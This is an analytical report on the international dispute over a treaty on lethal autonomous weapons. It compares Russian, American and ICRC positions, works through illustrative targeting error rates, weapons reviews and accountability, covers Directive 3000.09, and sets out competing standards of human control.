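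The way armed forces use autonomous weapons today partly explains why governments can regard existing law as sufficient. According to the ICRC, they mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and an operator supervises nearly all of them and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Existing rules are fairly easy to apply under these conditions, but the ICRC is concerned that armed forces are relaxing the conditions by using more mobile weapons against a wider range of targets.

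Russia leaves the hard cases to the judgement of the official who orders the attack. Its two papers contain no test of how much uncertainty about the eventual targets is too much.

### An illustrative attack

Invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search an area that holds 10 enemy tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. It carries enough warheads to attack everything it takes for a tank. It detects 95% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. On average, it then attacks:

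- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 tanks
- 200 × 0.02 = 4 civilian vehicles

Of 13.5 attacks, 4 are on civilian vehicles, or about 30%. The share is this high even though the munition classifies 98% of civilian vehicles correctly, because there are twenty of them for every tank. In an area without civilian vehicles, the same munition would not make this mistake.

The ICRC reads existing law as already forbidding the launch. Its paper describes a very similar case, in which a commander activates a weapon against a certain type of military vehicle although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The ICRC calls this an indiscriminate attack. A commander who knows the error rate and the traffic expects four such strikes, so the launch fits this description. The ICRC also considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander has no idea what else might trigger the munition.

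A government could answer that the law has never required perfection, since pilots and gunners also misidentify vehicles. It could treat the whole operation as one attack and ask only whether the civilian harm is excessive. Several states, including France, Germany and the United States, hold that the military advantage of an attack must be assessed as a whole. Destroying nine or ten tanks that are about to overrun a town is a large advantage, and some officers would accept the loss of four vehicles to achieve it.

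This answer is weak because proportionality normally concerns civilians harmed by an attack on something else, whereas here the munition would target the civilian vehicles themselves. The ICRC regards each selection and strike as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. If so, four of the attacks have no military objective, and tanks elsewhere in the valley can hardly justify them. But the ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an attack and when one begins.

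The duty of precaution could settle the matter without an answer to that question. If the commander could reduce the harm by using a drone whose operator checks each vehicle first, the law may require it. If jamming makes the drone useless, the answer again depends on the disputed rules. Existing law therefore probably forbids this attack, but a government could still argue that it is lawful, and no treaty sets a maximum error rate.

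### Weapons reviews

Postnikov's argument relies heavily on the weapons reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which binds Russia as a party. The United States and Israel also call existing law sufficient, but they are not parties to the Protocol and so are not bound by the article. The United States does conduct reviews under its own military policy, and the ICRC considers them essential for every state, whether or not it is a party.

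Russia stresses that Article 36 sets no procedure for a review and does not require a state to publish the result or inform anyone of it. This reading is accurate, but outsiders cannot rely on the article, mainly because they cannot check a review that a state keeps to itself. Russia sees no need for a universal mandatory procedure, least of all one designed for autonomous weapons, and offers only a voluntary exchange of good practice, within the limits of national security and trade secrets.

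The same secrecy makes it hard to establish how many states carry out reviews at all. Article 36 (2015), a campaign group named after the provision, told a meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2015 that few states complied, that transparency was lacking and that there was no common standard. It also said it was unclear how reviewers should assess how much human control a weapon needs to be lawful. The group advocates new rules, and its assessment is more than eleven years old. Practice may have improved since, but the law does not require governments to publish enough to prove it.

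Even a conscientious review has limits. The reviewer asks whether a weapon would be lawful in its normal or expected use. In the example, the answer depends mostly on where the commander sends the munition, because an error rate that is harmless in an empty desert would be disastrous on a busy road. The reviewer could approve the munition only for areas without civilian traffic, but this would protect civilians only if commanders knew of and obeyed the restriction. Another state could also approve the same munition without that restriction.

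The error rate may also change after the review. Tests cannot reproduce everything an enemy will do to deceive the sensors, and the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. If the munition mistook 10% of civilian vehicles for tanks instead of 2%, it would attack 20 of those vehicles on average, and about 68% of its attacks would be mistakes. The state has to review a weapon again when a software change alters how it selects targets, but it may have no chance to repeat the review if the weapon keeps learning after launch.

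The ICRC says that a rigorous legal review of a weapon should already lead a state to many of the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty. It objects to relying on these reviews alone because each state reviews its own weapons under its own interpretation of the law, and those interpretations differ.

### Who answers for an error

Governments agree in principle that people remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. All the parties to the Convention accepted in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines, and Russia holds the official who orders the weapon's use responsible. The ICRC likewise holds people accountable for the legal judgements behind an attack, though its legal paper does not cover the difficulty of enforcing this. Whether anyone would in fact be held accountable for the four civilian vehicles remains in dispute.

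Under international law, states can be held responsible for violations and individuals can be held criminally responsible. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) cover both in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, and under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I it may owe compensation for violations. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on what a person knew and intended. Article 85 of the same treaty makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach if the attacker acts wilfully and knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm.

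A commander who had read the test results and seen the traffic would have a poor defence. Blame is harder to assign if the manufacturer reported an error rate of 2% and the true rate in dust and heat was 10%. In that case, the commander trusted the review, the reviewer trusted the test data, and the engineers had tested the munition in a different climate. Each may have been careless, yet perhaps none had the knowledge that a criminal conviction requires. Russia includes developers and manufacturers among those responsible but does not explain how a court should divide the blame.

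Opponents of a treaty can fairly reply that this problem is not new, since an ordinary guided bomb can have a defective fin and a pilot can act on bad intelligence. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not change the mental element of war crimes unless it addressed that element directly, but it could create duties whose breach is easier to prove. Prosecutors may struggle to show that a commander foresaw excessive harm, but if a rule limited the munition to thirty minutes of operation, they could check the launch order and the elapsed time.

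Mako tests Russia's confidence in human responsibility against its conduct in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025, a 120% increase in casualties from the previous year. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that cannot be jammed, so the operator can watch and abort the strike until impact. Russia recommends this kind of human intervention in Geneva, but operators have used these drones to hunt civilians deliberately. Mako concludes that technical safeguards and a human in command do not by themselves ensure compliance with humanitarian law.

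This is strong evidence against trusting Russia's assurances, but weaker evidence that the law has a gap. A person chose the target in these attacks, so the drones were not autonomous weapons, and existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. The war in Ukraine mainly shows that legal duties have little effect without enforcement, and a government that ignores the existing rule could also ignore a new treaty.

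### What a new rule would add

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it proposes limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Users should, as far as feasible, be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off; otherwise it must destroy or neutralise itself.

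| Limit | Assumption | Civilian vehicles attacked, on average | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 civilian vehicles in the area | 4 | 30% |
| Smaller area | All 10 tanks but only 20 civilian vehicles inside it | 0.4 | 4% |
| Shorter duration | 25 of the 200 vehicles pass through in the time allowed | 0.5 | 5% |
| At most five strikes | Traffic unchanged | About 1.5 | 30% |
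| Only military objectives by nature | Traffic unchanged | 4 | 30% |
| No civilian objects present | The commander may not launch | 0 | None |

Limits on area and duration help most, provided that the munition still finds the tanks. A cap on strikes reduces the damage but not the proportion of errors. The limit on target types changes nothing here, because tanks are already military objectives by nature. It would matter if the commander were targeting pickup trucks that soldiers had taken over, because a munition would confuse these with civilian trucks far more often. At an error rate of 20%, it would attack, on average, 40 civilian vehicles and 9.5 of 10 military trucks, so about four-fifths of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

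A careful commander could impose all these limits today, and the duty of precaution may require some of them. Russia's list of control methods contains nearly the same limits as the ICRC's. The two sides therefore disagree more about who should set the limits than about which ones are sensible. Russia wants each state to set its own, while the ICRC wants one set that binds every party.

The claim that a treaty would add nothing is most convincing against a weak treaty. The ICRC itself worried about a text that would "merely restate" humanitarian law. In August 2026 it asked the expert group to add a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people and to restore a provision from earlier drafts restricting targets to military objectives by nature. Without such provisions, a protocol might do little more than make the 2019 principles binding.

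The claim that a treaty would be redundant does not hold for the ICRC's full proposal. The duty of proportionality allows some civilian harm. A rule that confined autonomous weapons to places without civilian objects would forbid using one against ten tanks if a single empty car stood nearby. This new restriction would prevent armed forces from carrying out some attacks that are lawful today. Postnikov objected to *additional* restrictions, which fits this better than the claim of redundancy. A government may have good military reasons to refuse such restrictions, but then its objection is that the treaty would change too much.

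Russia also concedes part of the case for clarifying the law. Its 2026 paper calls a clear and unified understanding of how the law applies to military AI "a necessary precondition for the States to fulfill their obligations". The ICRC gives almost the same reason for wanting new rules, but Russia proposes reaching that understanding through discussion and voluntary exchanges. This avoids freezing rules for a technology that is still changing, but leaves every government free to keep its own interpretation.

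States have often written specific rules for weapons that general law already covered. Humanitarian law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after two rounds of milder restrictions had failed to protect civilians. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts a weapon only if, among other things, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object and equipped to destroy and deactivate itself. Specific rules like these reduce the guesswork for commanders applying a general principle.

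The ICRC considers bans most effective when they come before armies have fielded a weapon, as with blinding lasers. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined UN Secretary-General António Guterres in warning that a race towards greater autonomy was already "well underway", ABC News reported. The number of mine victims fell greatly after a treaty banned the weapons, but the ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the treaty.

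## The American case for guidelines instead of a treaty

The United States agrees with Russia that existing law covers autonomous weapons, but it has usually been willing to write down with other states how armed forces should apply that law, as long as the text has no legal force. It took the same approach in November 2026, when it proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. American officials said little in public to explain the proposal. Fuller explanations of this approach date from earlier years, above all from March 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

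### How the position developed

The United States suggested guidance in the first year of the talks. The *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) proposed studying how states review new weapons and using the results to write a set of best practices, perhaps in time for the 2016 Review Conference. The parties did not produce the best practices, and by 2018 the United States was calling even a political declaration premature.

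Another American statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), presented the technology as a potential benefit to civilians. It described how to gain humanitarian benefits from autonomy as one of the group's main challenges. If a weapon that aims by itself hits the wrong building less often, a rule that delays it could lead to more deaths.

The State Department combined these ideas in a statement to Breaking Defense (2023), an American trade publication, saying that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. According to the publication's summary of the reasoning, a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it, and would not address the dangers of military AI outside weapons. That same year the United States and six allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, gave the expert group a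 set of draft articles. These listed weapons that states must not develop, such as ones designed to attack civilians, and ways to control the rest, such as limits on targets, duration and area. They resembled the two-tier approach, but the United States did not want to make them a treaty.

The United States voted for the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, it voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions. The change of administration may not be the only reason, because the texts also changed. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, while the 2025 resolution, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, called for completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation".

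### Speed, numbers and national control

One argument for guidelines is that AI changes faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology could be outdated six months after it is adopted. A government can reissue its own guidance within weeks, but the parties to the Convention need consensus to change a protocol.

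The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons, dates from November 2012 and stayed in force for ten years with only small changes, while machine learning transformed the field. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, not by what it is made of. A treaty could also define these weapons by their function.

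Even such a definition can become outdated. CSIS argues that the directive should now cover software that assigns targets to many drones at once, as well as the drones themselves. The speed of technological change is therefore a good reason to keep technical standards, such as test methods, out of a treaty, but a weaker reason to reject a briefly worded ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

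Guidelines are also supposed to be quicker to agree on than a treaty and to attract more states. They are quicker for the United States, because a president can endorse a political declaration without a vote, while a treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The United States did not accept the Convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers until 2009.

The main American-led declaration on military AI had 58 endorsing states by late 2024, fewer than the 98 that supported a binding instrument during the Geneva conference. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots estimated that only about a dozen states opposed one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Supporting a future treaty is easier for a government than accepting actual duties, so some of the 98 might never join. Washington may also care less about the number of states than about whether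 they include Russia and China, but neither endorsed the declaration.

The expert group's report of September 2026 shows that a text without legal force can also be slow to negotiate. Governments spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years. On the last day, American and Russian opposition still made diplomats doubt that they would reach agreement, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. They did agree, but Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute blamed the United States and Russia for watering the text down, The Straits Times reported. The American proposal for November then allowed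 another five years. A text that Washington and Moscow can both accept may need that long, but if it does, it is hard to argue for guidelines on the grounds that they are quick.

The argument about dangers outside weapons has more support. On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. The targeting used Maven, an AI system that did not flag that the site had become a school. The staff who reviewed the data also missed this. People approved the attack, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered it. Guidelines for all military AI would have covered it, but the United States had already endorsed some, and they did not prevent the strike.

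The remaining claim is that national controls put the law into practice. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to the same summary. This makes practical sense because a drone crew works from orders, training and rules of engagement, and somebody has to translate a legal duty into those before it affects an attack. The United States can point to Directive 3000.09 as a detailed example.

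### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to American forces and the officials who develop and buy their weapons. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Designers must make weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

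American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets out how the department may approve weapons that attack without that decision. A defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but this is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase.

Many of them must pass a senior review, which takes place twice:

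- Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends or else stop or ask for instructions, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review.
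- Before forces receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The three officials then look at test results, training, safeguards against failure and the final legal review.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though not the legal review. Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review at all:

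- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as missiles, not at people;
- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A ship's close-in defence gun is exempt under the second of these rules, and a small drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked is exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon. A new munition that searches a valley for tanks would need the review. The three officials could require tests among civilian traffic, but the directive sets no maximum error rate and does not forbid autonomous attacks on people. It also does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

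Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials and a working group to help them through the approval process, but set no major new limits on development. Some advocates and experts thought the revision would make it easier to get autonomous weapons approved.

The Pentagon does not tell the public how it applies the review. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever stopped a project. Congress gets more information because it has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report annually, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

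### The order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, still listed January 2023 as the latest update. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, one day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its report. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a long article on the Pentagon's plans for the new command, does not mention one.

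The memorandum gives few clues about which safeguards would change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders rigorous testing. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Three months later, the United States was reportedly one of the two states that had the word "reliable" removed from the expert group's text. If that account is right, Washington requires its own forces to use reliable AI but would not accept the same requirement in an international text, even one without legal force.

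Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, feared that a hurried revision would weaken the reviews. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned of mistaken attacks on American troops or civilians. An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace, he wrote, which could give an enemy a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. The two largely agree on what a good directive should contain, but disagree about whether military self-interest is enough to preserve it.

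Other decisions in 2026 suggest that the administration dislikes limits that go beyond the law, even when they come from American companies. The Pentagon decided in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In February and March, it took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

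Congress could make some of the directive's safeguards harder to remove, though a US law would not bind other countries. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. This text came largely from two Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

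### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States took its approach abroad with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented the declaration in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague and published a revised version that November. The text covers all military uses of AI, from weapons to software that supports decisions, and draws on Pentagon policy. Endorsing states say that they should:

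- conduct legal reviews and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
- train staff to understand the limits of AI systems and not to trust them too readily;
- test the systems for clearly defined uses throughout their service life;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration does not ban any weapon, and each government judges its own compliance. The revised version dropped the first version's statement about keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The declaration is probably most useful as a common vocabulary for armed forces that work together, and as a standard that an ally or a parliament can cite against a government that ignores it.

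The declaration's present standing is uncertain. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but it may be letting the declaration lapse without announcing a decision. The administration's June 2026 memorandum, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, does not mention the declaration or any other international commitment on military AI. It directs the State Department to work with allies against threats from foreign AI, but does not direct it to promote common rules.

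### What legal force would add

The three kinds of rule differ most in what a government must do to escape them.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | Protocol to the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | American forces and officials | Nobody, as a matter of law | States that accept it |
| How a government can escape it | Rewrite it or grant a waiver | Stop applying it | Give one year's notice |
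| During a war | The same | The same | Still bound until the war ends, if it is fighting when the year runs out |
| Outside checks | Reports to Congress | None | No standing inspectors |

American policy on anti-personnel mines shows how easily a national rule can change. Barack Obama restricted the use of these mines outside the Korean peninsula in 2014, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. None of them needed the consent of Congress or another state. A president could change the safeguards in Directive 3000.09 in the same way, so allies and adversaries could not rely on them beyond one presidency.

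Legally binding rules are not permanent either. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning such mines, because they feared a Russian attack. They had to give this notice publicly and wait six months before leaving, which gave other governments time to object. A protocol on autonomous weapons would require similar notice and, as the table shows, would be harder to leave in wartime. But the Convention has no inspectors to examine a weapon's software, so compliance would still depend largely on each state's honesty.

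Supporters of the American position reply that a treaty without the main producers restrains very little. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions partly supports this. More than 100 states have joined it, but the United States has not, and in 2023 it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Yet the treaty had some influence outside its membership. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because of the political climate.

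This reply is also awkward for the United States, which is one of the main producers and would be absent from a treaty on autonomous weapons only if it chose to be. Its stronger argument is that Russia or China might stay outside, or join and cheat, while American forces obeyed. Guidelines would reduce what the United States gives up, but they do not solve that problem, since a rival can ignore them even more easily than a treaty.

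### The summit in Spain and the limits of the American objection

The United States declined to join a non-binding declaration at the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its 20 principles and that China, like the United States, did not. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Governments were to share information about their national oversight only where this was consistent with national security.

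Most of this resembles the Political Declaration and would hardly have required major changes to Directive 3000.09. The United States had also endorsed the results of the two earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Fear of legal duties therefore cannot explain why it refused to endorse the result in Spain.

The American position might have been part of a wider rejection of international rules on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. But delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Fifty of the countries present did not endorse the text, and it is very unlikely that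 all of them opposed rules on principle.

The United States' actions in Geneva suggest a narrower objection. It is a party to all five of the Convention's existing protocols, so it has accepted binding limits on weapons there before. In 2026 it proposed a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons, although the five-year timetable would also have postponed any treaty. It opposed binding rules throughout, and it seems to have become more selective about non-binding ones since 2023. But it did not block the expert group's report in September or the new mandate in November, both of which needed consensus.

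## The dispute over definitions and human control

Kommersant reported that the opponents considered the demands for a new protocol premature and excessive. Delegates had raised both objections in the expert group. On this view, rules would be premature while states still disagree about which weapons the rules would cover, and excessive if they required more human control than existing law does.

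### The case for defining the weapons first

A government cannot obey a ban, or check that others obey it, without knowing what it covers. If the terms are vague, a cautious navy might give up the automatic gun that protects its ships, while a less scrupulous rival claims that the ban does not cover its own weapons. Postnikov, the Russian foreign ministry official, made a version of this argument in October. Officials who call a ban "premature" are not always objecting to its definitions, however. After 33 countries called for a treaty in 2023, American officials objected that a ban would be both premature and too narrow, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023). They wanted guidelines for every military use of AI.

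Small changes in wording can bring whole kinds of weapon under a definition or leave them out. Delegates argued about several such changes on 31 August 2026, the first day of the expert group's last session, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. This included weapons that people had only programmed with a set of potential targets, but not those for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the specific target.

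The main disagreement was about the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* noted that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had tried to avoid this dispute by removing an explanation of the term from the draft in January. The United States now wanted to limit the definition to weapons that engage a target "with lethal force", and India supported this. Russia wanted the words "causing death to a person", arguing that the group's mandate was about *lethal* weapons and that the draft would also cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure. China also asked for a narrower text. France replied that humanitarian law contains no definition of lethality.

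The three example weapons show how much depends on this choice.

| Weapon | Broad definition, as in the draft | Narrow definition, with Russia's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Covered | Covered only if the strike kills someone |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Covered | Not covered while it hits only missiles |
| Small drone following a vehicle its operator marked | Not covered | Not covered |
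| The same drone, with software that finds another vehicle | Covered | Covered only if the strike kills someone |

Russia's addition would exclude the gun, which few people want to ban, but it would make the rules hard to apply to the munition. The crew cannot know at launch whether anyone will be standing next to the radar, so it could not know whether the rules applied. A lawyer reviewing the weapon years earlier would have even less information. The American wording partly avoids this problem because it describes the force used, not the result. Governments could still argue about whether a gun uses lethal force when it shoots at a missile, since nobody is on board.

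Russia wanted a narrower definition in some respects, but it insisted that the definition cover systems whose sensors, command units and weapons are in different places. It accepted most of the draft's other compromises.

Another dispute concerned the draft's exclusion of weapons for which personnel had chosen a "specific target" or a "group of targets". The ICRC warned that a government could call all tanks a group of targets and so exempt a munition that searched for any tank it could find. In den Bosch had suggested "specific group of targets" to prevent this, but Pakistan doubted that it would help, because armed forces usually identify groups by their characteristics. Brazil objected that a munition might search for one specific target for hours or days while the surroundings changed completely. It therefore wanted to exclude a weapon only if people had also chosen the time and circumstances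 of the attack.

South Africa proposed covering weapons that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to make identification more certain. Read literally, the wording would have exempted weapons that identify targets badly.

### Regulating a use or an effect

Supporters of a treaty reply that states can start without a perfect definition. Pakistan told the group that no arms control instrument under the Convention had begun with one. The protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and India recalled that governments have disagreed about those words ever since. States can therefore agree on rules with an imperfect definition, but they may have to live with the gaps.

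Negotiators can also rely less on the definition by regulating what a weapon does or how people use it. The Convention's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs. A rule for autonomous weapons could similarly forbid attacks whose effects nobody can foresee, or require a weapon to stop searching after a set time.

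The two-tier approach defines autonomous weapons broadly, then prohibits some and restricts the rest. In the expert group's draft, as Nigeria described it, the first tier prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and any others that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law. The second tier allows the rest under conditions such as limits on targets and area, a responsible chain of command, testing, and a way to switch the weapon off.

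A broad definition does less harm under this approach because, as Chile and Pakistan both stressed, it does not decide what is forbidden. The ship's gun would be a lawful autonomous weapon, but its crew would have to be able to turn it off. The radar-homing munition would also be lawful if its crew limited the area and duration of its search. A version that roamed a whole region for a week, with no way to recall it, might fall into the first tier. Stop Killer Robots wanted a broad definition in 2025 because it expected states to write the prohibitions and duties within that scope.

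The United States did not object to this structure in a non-binding text. On 3 September its delegate said the draft dealt well with the need for both prohibitions and regulation and was a sufficiently robust basis for moving the conversation forward, according to the United Nations transcript. Some supporters of a treaty thought the first tier too weak. The Holy See and Sri Lanka wanted it to include weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots called the draft a bare minimum because it left those weapons out.

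The approach weakens the claim that a treaty must wait for a definition, though it does not end the dispute, because states still have to agree on the duties in the second tier. The expert group also weakened that claim on 4 September, when it adopted a working definition by consensus, with the consent of the United States and Russia. Kommersant reported that the September document contained agreed basic concepts on defining and using the weapons. Six weeks later, Postnikov still wanted states to define their terms, including "artificial intelligence". The working definition does not use that term, and Chile had pointed out that it also covers weapons without AI.

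Opponents can fairly answer that a working definition is not a treaty definition. The draft left states free to modify the definition and to include or exclude particular weapons later. Italy, which supported binding rules, proposed settling such exclusions while negotiating an instrument. The unfinished definition is therefore a weak reason to refuse negotiations, though it is a good reason to conduct them carefully.

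### Three standards of human control

Nearly all governments say humans must remain responsible for autonomous weapons, but they have used three different standards for what this means in practice.

Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control", which has no agreed legal definition. Kommersant describes human control as an operator's ability to intervene in selecting and attacking a target. Sri Lanka wants people to supervise the weapon in real time. The ICRC asks for less. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the group on 1 September that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

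The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A commander can exercise this judgment before launch, by deciding where and when to send the weapon. The appropriate level depends on the situation. This standard may be weakening within the United States. A January 2026 Defense Department memo on AI apparently removed a similar requirement for operators, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Directive 3000.09 remained in place.

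Russia accepts human control as a principle but rejects a common standard for it. Gerald Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that Russia has repeatedly called attempts to set one, such as "meaningful human control", inappropriate and unrelated to existing law. In September 2026 a Russian delegate repeated that states should decide the specific forms of control, according to the United Nations transcript of the Review Conference's preparatory committee.

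A hypothetical attack shows the difference. A crew launches a drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles along ten kilometres of road during the next hour. After forty minutes, refugees in cars and tractors turn onto the road. The table's second column follows the moderate version of meaningful human control that the ICRC and Norway described, not Sri Lanka's version.

| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Each state decides |
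|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The crew must understand the drone and limit its targets, area and time so that it can foresee the effects | The commander must make a judgement suited to the situation, and this may be enough | The commander must plan the attack and answer for it, under national rules |
| When the refugees appear | If the law requires a new decision, the crew must be able to apply it to the drone | The crew should step in if this is feasible | The crew does what its own state requires |
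| If jamming cuts the link | The drone must be able to stop by itself, or the crew should have allowed it less time | The drone may continue within its approved time and area | The state decides in advance |
| Who sets the standard | All parties together | American officials | Each government |

The first two standards are closer than their slogans make them sound. Norway did not ask for constant direct control, and the United States proposed that people should be able to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack "to the extent feasible". The United States considered three things always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. In one place it wanted stronger wording than the draft, so that people would have to limit a weapon's effects where the law required it, rather than only be able to.

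Pakistan pointed out that the two sides still disagreed about whether the law requires only care from commanders or also a weapon that lets people act on a new decision during the attack. If care is enough, a commander who planned the attack diligently has complied, even if nobody could have stopped the drone when the refugees appeared. Ireland proposed the stricter requirement, under which people would have to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon was operating.

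Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which seemed to contradict autonomy. In air defence, it said, a person has only seconds and could not usefully intervene. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway replied that, on its reading of the wording, people would have to be able to apply a new decision only when the law required them to make one.

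Singapore's objection is strong for the ship's gun, although the ship's crew can still switch it off between attacks. It is much weaker for the drone on the road. A crew has enough time to act in the twenty minutes left after the refugees appear, though jamming might prevent it from doing so. A general rule could allow for both cases if it distinguished between them.

None of the three standards guarantees that a person who can intervene will know when to do so. INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, warned that a system might remain nominally under human control while pursuing its goal in ways the commander never intended. INHR wanted commanders to be able to understand and direct such systems as well as stop them.

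### Why Israel and others found the rules excessive

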